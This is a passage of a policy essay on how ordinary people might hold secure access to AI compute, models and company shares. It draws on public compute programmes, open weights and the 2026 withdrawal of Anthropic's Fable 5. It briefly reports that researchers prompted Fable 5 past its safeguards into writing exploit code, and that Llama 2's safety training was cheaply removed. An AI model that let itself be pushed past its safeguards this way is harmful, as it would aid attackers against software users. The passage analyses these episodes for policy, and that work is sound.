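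A title to part of the machines would be more secure, provided that a public register recorded it and no terms of use could sign it away. American warehouse law offers a possible model. If several farmers store grain in one bin, they own the contents in common according to their shares, so the grain is not the warehouse's to lose. People could own a hall of chips in the same way. (They could not own the processing in this way, because nobody can store an hour that goes unused.)

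A farmer can load her share of the grain onto a truck, but a person who owns a small fraction of a chip can't take it home, and the chip is useless without power, cooling, a fast network and staff. For the owner's title to be worth something if the operator failed, the law would have to bring in a new operator quickly, much as American regulators often move a failed bank's depositors to another bank over a weekend. The owner would also need protection from a solvent operator that refused to run her jobs. Title to the machines therefore solves most of the security problem but leaves much of the usability problem.

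### How much an equal share would be

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. If the state took over the site and divided its power capacity equally among 340 million US residents, each would get about 2.8 watts, less than most LED bulbs use.

A modern AI chip needs very roughly 2 kilowatts, counting its share of cooling and networking. About 720 people would therefore share each chip, each getting two minutes a day, or 12 hours a year. If such a chip rents for $4 an hour, one person's share is worth about $49 a year. The power and price figures are round assumptions, but the share would fail the sufficiency test even if they were wrong by a factor of three.

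The share would be more useful than its price suggests, because a chip can process many people's requests at once. If the chip produces 1,000 tokens a second in total, two minutes a day gives the translator 120,000 tokens, which is enough for all her ordinary work and more text than she could check in a day. She could not run a small firm on AI agents, though, because an agent that works for hours on its own, rereading files and correcting its mistakes, can use millions of tokens in a day. The two minutes also assume that xAI gives up the entire site; if a state took a tenth of it, she would get 12 seconds a day.

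Training a model takes many chips at the same time, usually in the same place, with very fast connections between them. Averages also hide this requirement, which matters more for concentrated power. A group of universities that wanted to train a model on 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, would need the yearly shares of about 59,000 people. A large union could collect that many, so pooling could let ordinary people support a new developer, which none of them could do alone.

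However, a right to pool hours is of little use if the provider may deliver them on chips scattered across fifty sites, or a few at a time over the year. The 59,000 people would need a right to a block of neighbouring chips, reserved for a stated month. Pooling could also help people who are already rich, because if holders may sell their shares, a wealthy buyer can assemble the same block as the union. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes Altman as imagining a future in which everyone feels ten times richer but perhaps ten people who gather a lot of compute become trillionaires.

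Scheduling affects individuals too, because people tend to want their computers at the same time of day. If everyone spent their two minutes between ten and eleven in the morning, demand in that hour would be 24 times what the site could supply. Unless the credit included rules about who waits, the provider would decide. Farmers who share irrigation channels in eastern Spain and New Mexico have long dealt with a similar problem by giving each farm a turn at the water. A good compute credit would also specify when its holder can use it, perhaps with a small part guaranteed at busy times and the rest available overnight.

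### Ageing chips and cheaper processing

If a dollar buys twice as much processing every two and a half years, which is close to the historical trend, then in five years the translator's 12 hours on a 2026 chip would still do the same amount of work, but anyone could buy that work for about $12 instead of $49. Her credit would be just as useful for a fixed task, such as checking her contracts, but less useful for competing with agencies that by then use four times as much processing for the same money.

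Improvements in the models have the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. A person with a credit for chip time would gain from this, because she could run a better model in the same two minutes. Someone with a credit for tokens from a particular model would not gain unless the provider let her switch models, and her credit might become worthless when the provider retired that model.

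A share in a data centre loses value as the hardware ages. Large technology companies generally write off their servers over about five or six years, after which a part-owner would have a fraction of some old machines in a building that still costs money to run. The owners would have to save part of their income for replacements. If they instead had to pay when replacements were due, and lost their shares if they couldn't, the poorest would lose theirs first, much as small farmers lost their land after bad harvests.

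Whether a right to compute keeps its value depends on who has to pay to replace the hardware. A public fund could own the machines, replace them on schedule and give every resident a fixed percentage of the capacity. The compute each resident receives would then grow with the total capacity, but residents would have to trust a future legislature to keep buying chips.

### A machine at home

A computer at home avoids many of these difficulties. Its owner doesn't have to wait in a queue or accept new prices every year, and she can work offline if she runs an open-weight model on it. The state can seize the machine only through a legal process. It is the most secure and usable of these holdings, but it is small and fairly expensive.

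Sam Altman considers it wasteful for people to own the hardware that runs their AI models. In October 2026 he told the Cheeky Pint podcast that many people want to run models on their own computers and wrongly assume that this would remove the need for data centres. The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* quotes his objection that a limited world supply of memory chips would sit in people's homes and be used 5 per cent of the time. He wants the chips in the cloud, where they would be kept in use. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM* notes that this position defends OpenAI's business model, since the company mainly sells closed models that run in data centres. OpenAI has also helped to create the shortage. According to Engadget's *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM*, it has tied up roughly 40 per cent of the world's memory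 output through various agreements, and demand from AI data centres has pushed up the price of almost everything that contains memory.

Altman is right that sharing machines reduces waste, because each chip does more work. But people also keep fire extinguishers they almost never use, because they want one within reach if there is a fire. Similarly, people accept hardware that sits idle 95 per cent of the time partly to avoid depending on anyone else. Altman described such dependence in the same interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). He recalled a day when Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, stopped working inside OpenAI. He said his staff had not quite forgotten how to program, but the outage made him wonder what would happen if people couldn't.

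Measured by electricity, a home computer compares well with an equal share of Colossus 2. A gaming computer that draws 500 watts and runs 5 per cent of the time averages 25 watts, about nine times the 2.8-watt share. This overstates the gaming computer's relative computing power, because data-centre chips do more work per watt and spread part of the work over many users. Most home computers also have too little memory for the largest models. But the owner of a home computer can run it all night without taking computing time from anyone else.

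Cost is the greater obstacle. A home machine that can run strong models costs thousands of dollars, so without help, most buyers will be people who were already fairly independent. Thirty translators could share a server in a rented room, which would reduce the cost per person and the time the machine sits idle. They would then depend on each other and on whoever kept the key, but they would be able to reach that person directly.

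### Public machines for approved projects

Governments that supply compute today mostly give it to people who apply with a project. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation. Other federal agencies contribute supercomputer time, and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donate computing services. Researchers and teachers submit proposals, and reviewers choose which ones receive an allocation for a limited period, so a translator who wanted compute for everyday work wouldn't qualify.

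California has planned something similar. SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law, provided for a consortium to design a public cloud called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. The consortium must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and lawmakers would still have to pay for the machines.

India has gone furthest in lowering the price of compute. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies supply the chips and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for start-ups, researchers, students and other eligible users. By late 2025 the scheme had about 38,000 chips at an average of roughly 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Dividing them equally among 1.4 billion people would have given each person 14 minutes of chip time a year. The government instead let the start-up Sarvam use about 4,000 of the chips for six months to build an Indian language model.

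India's choice makes sense if the goal is more competition among developers. Four thousand chips in one place can produce a model, and ordinary Indians may gain more from a new supplier than from 14 minutes of chip time each. But the official who selects one start-up can reject another, and the winner has a reason to stay on good terms with the ministry. Programmes that allocate compute by application pass the sufficiency test only for the few applicants they choose, and they do so by giving officials the sort of discretion that worried Charles Reich.

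Under the *Roth* rule, an applicant usually has no protected claim to an allocation. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling research grants that no longer fitted its priorities. It ended more than a thousand within weeks, including many on misinformation or diversity. An agency with the same freedom over computing time could stop a project halfway through a training run.

Reich's safeguards would fit these programmes well. An agency could publish its criteria, explain refusals and promise not to withdraw an allocation before its end date except for misuse. It could also keep politics out of selection by having reviewers judge technical merit and then drawing lots among the proposals that pass. For small amounts, the state could let any resident book time without applying. Large blocks are scarce, so they would still need a selection process.

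### The right to compute

Some American legislators have created a different kind of right, which limits government restrictions on computing but does not provide anyone with hardware. Montana's governor signed the first such law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to privately own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

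American courts apply a very similar test to many limits on free speech, and governments often fail it. Suppose a Montana town bans residents from running image generators at home because someone might make a fake video of a neighbour. Preventing that harm would count as a compelling interest, since the Act expressly includes protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes. But a court would probably strike down the ban, because the town could punish the distributors without restricting everyone else's computers.

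The Act also lists other compelling interests, including preventing fraud and nuisances from data centres. An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature would have accepted only interests in public health or safety. The final version dropped that limit, which gives the state more room to justify a restriction. The sponsors also gave up a plan to require a shutdown capability for AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as power plants, and required a risk management policy instead.

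Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) places the provision among the rules on state agency actions that affect private property. The provision binds only state and local government, so the translator could not invoke it if OpenAI closed her account, and it would not have prevented the federal directive that interrupted access to Fable 5 in June 2026. By the four tests, the provision makes a home computer somewhat more secure and does nothing for a person who can't afford one. A later Montana legislature could also repeal it by an ordinary vote, unless the courts agree with the Act's claim that the state constitution already contains this right.

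Legislators in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina have introduced similar measures. Ohio's House Bill 392 of 2025 would create an ordinary statute like Montana's. New Hampshire's proposal, from the same year, was a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of the voters. An amendment is harder to pass than a statute but much harder for a later legislature to remove.

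Supporters and critics of these laws disagree about who will benefit. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, presents Montana's Act as a guarantee for both individuals and organisations, and says it filled a gap in state and even global law. The Act may one day help a person who wants to run an open-weight model at home, if a state tries to forbid such models. But hardly any American government is currently trying to take away people's computers, while many counties have paused or refused new data centres because of noise, water use or strain on the electricity grid.

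Data-centre builders could use the Act's wording to challenge local decisions. "Computational resources" include infrastructure of any kind, and the government actions that the Act covers include permits and local ordinances, so a county that refused a permit for a large data centre might have to defend its decision under the strict test. The nuisance exception would help the county if residents complained about noise or vibration. It might not help if they complained that the data centre would raise their electricity bills, because higher prices are not normally a nuisance in law. The county could still argue that affordable electricity is a compelling interest, since the Act's list is not exhaustive, but the company would have far more lawyers to contest the point.

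## Access to models and copies of their weights

A person with a home computer still needs a model to run on it, and the value of a compute credit depends on which models its holder may use. Most people who use a model have a subscription, which is a contract with the company that runs it. A government can pay for the subscription, as Malta does for some of its residents. A law could also require the company to serve anyone who meets certain conditions, as electricity companies must. Instead of subscribing, a person can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and run it without relying on the developer.

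| | Who can end it | Who can change the model | Who can read the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The provider, or a government that orders it to | The provider | The provider, and courts that can compel it |
| Publicly funded subscription | The provider, or the government that pays | The provider, within its agreement with the government | As above, and perhaps the government that pays |
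| Legal right to be served | The provider for reasons the law allows, or the legislature | The provider, unless the law forbids it | As for a subscription |
| Copy of the weights | Nobody at a distance | The holder | The holder, and anyone who can search the machine |

Providers keep conversations for both safety and legal reasons. Anthropic requires customers of its Fable 5 model to let it store their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, because The New York Times wanted evidence for its copyright case.

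### Public subscriptions in Malta and South Korea

Malta's AI għal Kulħadd ("AI for All") programme gives a free year of Microsoft 365 Personal or ChatGPT Plus, one of OpenAI's paid plans, to residents aged 14 and over who complete three courses on AI and pass the assessments. The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) reports that 15,839 people, nearly 3 per cent of the population, had finished the courses and received a subscription within seven weeks of the launch.

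The course requirement would probably satisfy Reich, since knowing something about AI is relevant to using it. But the subscription lasts only a year, after which a resident who relies on ChatGPT must pay for it herself unless the government extends the offer. By then she may have the kind of history that made it hard for Belo to leave Claude. The free year could therefore make her more dependent on OpenAI, although what she learned in the courses will help her with any provider.

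In a much larger effort, South Korea's science ministry opened bidding on 13 July for a free, unlimited chatbot and public-service agent, according to Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*. The programme runs through 2030, and at least half of it must use Korean models. On 28 August the ministry chose three of the six consortia that applied, Nam (2026) reported in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*. The telecom companies SK Telecom and KT lead two of them, and Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, leads the third.

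The ministry first planned a public test for September but by early September had moved it to October, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026). On 2 December it set the official launch for 15 December, while each company's service was still in final review, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026), so it is too early to judge take-up. Kakao hopes for 5 million monthly users by the end of December and 10 million by the end of 2027.

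TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* reports that the state is supplying 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year and plans to subsidise running costs from 2027. If 52 million people shared those chips equally, each would get less than a second of chip time a day. The companies also have their own chips, and many residents will rarely use the service. But even with no limit on use, the operators still have to decide whose requests wait and which go to a smaller model.

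The programme may make South Korea more independent without making individual users more independent. The Business Times' *South Korea bets free AI can loosen ChatGPT’s grip* describes it as an attempt to make domestic AI mainstream before foreign models cement their lead. The American government would find it much harder to switch off a Korean model running in Korea, although the state's chips come from an American company. Individual users would depend on the three operators and on a ministry that could change the programme or let it lapse in 2030.

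Privacy matters more here than in Malta because the Korean services are meant to apply for public benefits and make payments on the user's behalf. Telecompaper's *Korea outlines plans for 'AI for Everyone' services* mentions privacy and security measures among the ministry's preparations. An important safeguard would be requiring officials to get a court order before reading a conversation. The welfare investigators in Reich's Chicago cases had to search a mother's home to find out who visited her, but she might well share that information with an AI agent helping her fill in a benefits form.

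President Lee Jae Myung has also proposed vouchers that people could spend on the AI service of their choice, and a "data dividend" for users whose data improve the services. The government is still studying both ideas, according to *Coreea de Sud oferă inteligență artificială gratuită populației*, a Romanian report based on the Yonhap news agency. Vouchers would probably make users more independent than free accounts would, because a dissatisfied user could leave one company without losing the subsidy.

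### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The American order against Fable 5 in June 2026 tested how secure a subscription is when the provider wants to keep serving its customers.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. The Commerce Department's letter barring foreign nationals from access arrived on 12 June. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

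The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

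Lawyers doubted that export law applied this broadly. The rules cover sending technology abroad and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic has probably not released the technology to people who use Fable 5, because they see its answers but not its weights or source code. The department could reply that a competitor can copy many of a model's abilities by training on large numbers of its answers (distillation). The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere.

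Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's legal theory at least plausible on its face. But he points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered remote access.

The government's defenders said the danger was serious and Anthropic had refused to address it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Anthropic maintained that the vulnerabilities were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic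 stood to benefit from that result, but an outsider with access to the Amazon report could check it.

Others suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Brown recalls in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The administration then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge provisionally blocked that label. Sacks denied that the June order was related to this dispute. The public evidence does not settle the matter, but the order gave no specific reasons, which invited suspicion.

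On 26 June, according to Tech Policy Press, the department allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the letter.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. Anthropic says the classifier works more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and those requests then go to the older Opus 4.8 model. A programmer could therefore get her subscription back and still find that the model no longer did some of the work it had done on 11 June.

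The episode also gave the government more influence over Anthropic. The company promised the government expanded early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious ways around their safeguards, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic wants stronger regulation. But an executive order of 2 June had made early access voluntary, and Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. Reich's television owner had much the same reason for selling to the buyer that officials preferred. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

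### What better procedure could have done

A prompt hearing would probably have helped most, because much of the dispute was over whether Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, which an independent panel could have tested over a weekend. If it could, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone. In a real emergency the government might have to act before the hearing, but a statute could make its order lapse after a few days unless the panel confirmed it.

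Anthropic's customers would also need a right to take part, since the company might settle on terms that suit it better than them. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to vacate the order. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that its client dropped the case once access returned. The lawsuit therefore never tested whether the order was lawful.

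Legion would have struggled to get compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire production. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the buyer nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A statute could provide compensation, but a subscriber who pays $20 a month would get only about $13 for 19 lost days, even if she had no use for Anthropic's other models. For a business like Legion, the main loss would be the work of rebuilding its product. If officials had to pay for that work, they might think harder before issuing a broad order, but they might also hesitate when the danger was real.

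Longer notice would have given customers time to move their work, but also given attackers time to use the bypass. A duty to serve would not have helped, because Anthropic could have cited the government's order. Identity checks would have kept Fable 5 available to Americans, but they would also let a provider cut off customers of any nationality, whether by its own choice or a government's.

### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

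OpenAI threatened a different kind of cut-off in August 2026. On 14 August, Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the owner of Cursor, a popular programming tool that lets developers choose between models from several companies. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then.

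OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. In its announcement, OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, objected that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But he also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could switch to Claude within Cursor or connect their own OpenAI account, though Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) warned that connecting an account would cost extra and would not work with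 autocomplete or background agents. For most developers the change would have been a nuisance, and 76 days' notice, the maximum under the contract, was enough to prepare.

The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that also covers OpenAI's GPT-6 models. By then SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement includes stronger protections on how OpenAI's models and their outputs may be used. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. It cites a guess by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI did not want to lose revenue from a popular tool before going public.

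SpaceX could negotiate because it had something OpenAI wanted, but individual developers had no part in the talks. A just-cause rule like the one for American car dealers might have required OpenAI to show that Cursor itself had broken the terms or was about to. OpenAI could object that it would have to keep supplying a competitor until the competitor had copied its model. A narrower rule would avoid this by requiring OpenAI to serve any developer who pays for her own account, whichever editor she uses. This would have protected Cursor's users without obliging OpenAI to contract with SpaceX.

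### Retired models and the duty to serve

Providers also routinely end access when they retire old models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models on 11 December 2026 in its API, the service through which other companies' software uses them. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its usual six months' notice. After the shutdown, requests for GPT-5 will return an error. The recommended replacement for the cheap GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input text and two and a half times as much for output text, though OpenAI also sells a smaller model that costs less than GPT-5 mini.

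Google redirects some requests to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This keeps the customer's software working but may change the answers and the bill. A translator of medical leaflets might prefer an error message, because she would notice it at once.

A customer can also lose work she has paid for. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some models, or train them further on their own examples. If a translation agency has fine-tuned one of the retiring models on ten years of its corrected texts, it keeps the texts, but its customised model stops working on the same day as the original, and it has to pay to train a new one. Nineteenth-century English tenant farmers had a similar complaint, because a landlord could end a tenancy and keep the benefit of the drains the tenant had laid. An Act of 1883 gave departing tenants a right to compensation for many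 such improvements. A statute could similarly require a provider to pay for retraining if it retires a model soon after selling the fine-tuning.

A duty to serve might help these customers, whereas a hearing would not, just as it would not have helped the drivers in Austin. English common law long required innkeepers and carriers to accept any traveller who could pay, and modern utilities have similar duties. American railways need permission from a federal board to abandon a line, and anyone who wants to keep the line open may offer to buy or subsidise it. A comparable rule for AI would let customers who still need GPT-5 pay OpenAI to keep it running, or pay another company to run it under licence. OpenAI could reasonably object that chips running an old model are unavailable for new ones, and that a second host would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

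American courts are unlikely to create a duty to provide access to AI models. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court repeated that even a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with, with limited exceptions. A legislature could impose a duty, but it would also have to decide what counts as a reasonable price and a good reason for refusal. Regulated utilities often accept such obligations in return for a protected territory, and a similar bargain in AI would strengthen the largest providers. A sensible compromise might apply the duty only to those providers and require them only to accept all lawful customers on published terms and give long notice before retiring a model.

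Boulos (2025) proposes a different duty in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*. He argues that people should have a legal right to use AI agents of their choice on the platforms they depend on, and complains that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools. Boulos works for Imbue, which builds tools for such agents, so the right would help his employer. But he identifies a dependence that would remain even if a model were perfectly secure. If the translator's agent cannot log in to the website where she finds clients, she will still have to do that part of the work herself.

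### Keeping a copy

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can keep using the model after its developer retires it. OpenAI plans to withdraw whisper-1, which turns speech into text, from its API in February 2027. But it published the weights of the Whisper models in 2022, so a journalist who has downloaded them can keep transcribing interviews as long as she has a computer that can run the models. Many open-weight models come with a licence that the developer cannot revoke. Some licences restrict use, but to enforce one, the developer would have to find the user and sue her rather than simply close her account.

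Whether a model can run on a home computer depends mainly on memory. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, was running Qwen 3.8 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop in November. The model has about 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more memory than most laptops have. Rounding the weights to 4 bits makes the answers slightly worse but reduces the total to about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory.

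Speed depends on how fast the computer can read those weights, because a model of this type uses nearly all of them for each token it writes. If the laptop's memory can deliver 270 gigabytes a second, the model can write at most

270 ÷ 13.5 = 20 tokens per second

or about 15 English words. A 400-word page would take roughly half a minute.

This is enough for much of the translator's work. A home model can draft a translation for her to correct, summarise a contract, answer questions about her files, or help with a spreadsheet formula, all while confidential documents stay on her own computer. It is much less suitable for a coding agent that works through a large program overnight, because writing a million tokens at this speed would take about 14 hours. It also makes more mistakes on difficult problems than the largest models do, and without a search tool it has no information about events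 after its training.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. However, the largest open-weight models have around a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so they need a server. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single consumer graphics card typically matched the best models of up to a year earlier. Last year's best model may be good enough for checking a contract, but it may not be good enough for negotiating with a company that uses this year's.

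A home copy is as secure and usable as the computer it runs on, but its long-term value is less certain. It keeps working, but it falls behind newer models unless somebody releases a better one to replace it. Companies publish weights for business reasons, such as attracting developers or undercutting a competitor's prices, and may stop when those reasons no longer apply. A public institution could be a steadier source. In 2025 Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open model, Apertus, with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. But these institutions depend on public money, and a cut in the next Swiss budget could end the series, though people would keep the copies they already have.

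### The safety objection

Nobody can recall a published model, which is also the main argument against publishing the most capable ones. When Anthropic learned of the Amazon bypass, it trained a new classifier and put it between every user and Fable 5. If it had published the weights in June, people who wanted to attack computers could have kept the old version and run it without the classifier. They would also have had the abilities of Mythos 5, because the two products use the same underlying model.

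Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection once its weights are public. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot close the account of a person who misuses it, and usually never learns about that person.

Supporters of open models reply that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers should measure the "marginal risk" of an open model compared with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. This comparison matters for Anthropic's tests because Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2.7, has published the weights of its Kimi K2 models. If an open model could already reproduce the disputed exploit, publishing another model with only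 that ability would have added little risk. But the same argument could justify releasing each slightly better model because it adds only a little risk beyond the last. It also does not apply to the first open model that can do something really dangerous.

Open models also help defenders. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said in response to the Fable order that all AI models need to help people find flaws, or defence will not be able to scale. A small hospital with its own copy could check its software without sending it to an outside company. The argument is strong where defenders can fix a flaw quickly, but many hospitals take months to install updates. It is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can quickly protect people against a new virus.

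A political reply is that if only a few companies and governments hold the most powerful models, they may use them against everyone else. The Fable order showed that one government can try to exclude the rest of the world, and publishing the weights makes such exclusion much harder. However, a state with 100,000 chips can still run vastly more copies than a translator with a laptop. Wide release would protect her against losing access, but less against someone with far more computing power.

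Releasing open models several months after closed ones could reduce the conflict between safety and independence, because defenders could use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has the same tools. The four-month lag already gives defenders some of this time by accident, though it may be too short for a hospital or a power grid. People who run models at home have to use older ones, which is a modest drawback for most office work.

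Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about biological threats from the training data of a fairly small model. The model strongly resisted later attempts to teach it the subject with up to 300 million tokens of text, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce its general abilities. It could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt. Filtering will probably work less well for cyberattacks, because a model that is good at repairing software has learned much of what it would need to attack software. A government that wanted people to have a model nobody could take away might therefore start with one that translates, drafts letters and keeps accounts well, and wait longer before releasing the models that are best at programming.

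## Shares in AI companies and the right to sell them

Someone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model risks the model, or the computer that runs it, becoming obsolete. Data and compute credits carry similar risks. Shares in AI companies avoid most of this risk, because a person who owns a small part of every large AI company receives some of the profits whichever product succeeds, even one that nobody has invented yet.

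Shares also pay best when people are most likely to need the money. If competition keeps AI prices close to cost, shares in AI companies will earn little, but anyone will be able to buy AI cheaply from several suppliers. If a few companies drive out the rest and charge high prices, shareholders will get part of the proceeds. This works only for people with shares in all the likely winners, because holding shares in a single company carries much the same risk as choosing a single model.

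However, owning shares in an AI company doesn't give someone the right to use its models. If Anthropic closes a shareholder's Claude account, she can spend her dividends on a competitor's model, but money won't help her if every good provider refuses to serve her. Shares usually carry votes, but a few votes among billions won't affect the company's decisions.

Much therefore depends on who holds the shares. A state fund can own them and vote at shareholder meetings, or it can leave decisions to the company and only pass on the dividends. The law can also put shares in each person's account. Suppose an AI company plans to cancel the cheap subscription that millions of small businesses use. A voting fund could block the plan, but whoever ran the fund would also have a say in everything else the company did. A dividend fund would pay residents slightly more if the plan raised profits. Individual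 shareholders could vote against the plan but would almost certainly lose.

### Property-owning democracy

The British economist James Meade feared in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964) that automation would lower wages and enrich whoever owned the machines. He imagined a country in which a few rich owners employed many of the others as servants. He preferred a "property-owning democracy", where nearly everyone has some capital and earns income from it as well as from work. He proposed heavier taxes on large gifts and inheritances to keep breaking up the biggest fortunes.

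The philosopher John Rawls borrowed the phrase "property-owning democracy" and made a political argument for the idea. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001) he contrasted it with a welfare state that lets a small class own most productive wealth and then helps those who fall behind. He thought such a class would come to control political life as well, however generous the help. A property-owning democracy would instead spread capital and education widely at the outset, so that citizens could deal with each other as equals. Rawls wanted to prevent any small group from owning so much, whereas Reich wanted to limit what the state could do with wealth it had handed out.

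Meade later suggested that the state should own a large part of the country's shares, leave management to the companies and pay everyone a "social dividend" from its share of the profits. He called this topsy-turvy nationalisation because it reversed what British governments had done when they nationalised industries after the Second World War. They had taken over the management but owed the former owners so much compensation that little profit was left.

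### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the state to have both. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June 2026, would require large AI companies to transfer half of their equity to a federal fund. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, large models or advanced robots. Each company would issue new shares until the fund owned half of every class, so a company with a billion shares would issue another billion. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. (They would argue that this takes their property without compensation.)

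*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, bases its $7 trillion figure on current valuations. Divided among 340 million people, that is about $20,600 each, although nobody could withdraw their part. The office expects an annual payout of 5 per cent, or just over $1,000 a person. A more cautious 4 per cent would provide about $820.

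For a poor family of four, $3,280 a year is a lot of money. But if the freelance translator lost $25,000 a year of work to AI, her $820 would replace about 3 per cent of it. To replace all of it at a 4 per cent payout, she would need shares worth $625,000, about 30 times her part of the fund. AI companies could become that valuable only by taking over a very large part of the economy. Some people in the industry expect roughly that, and she would need the shares most if it happened.

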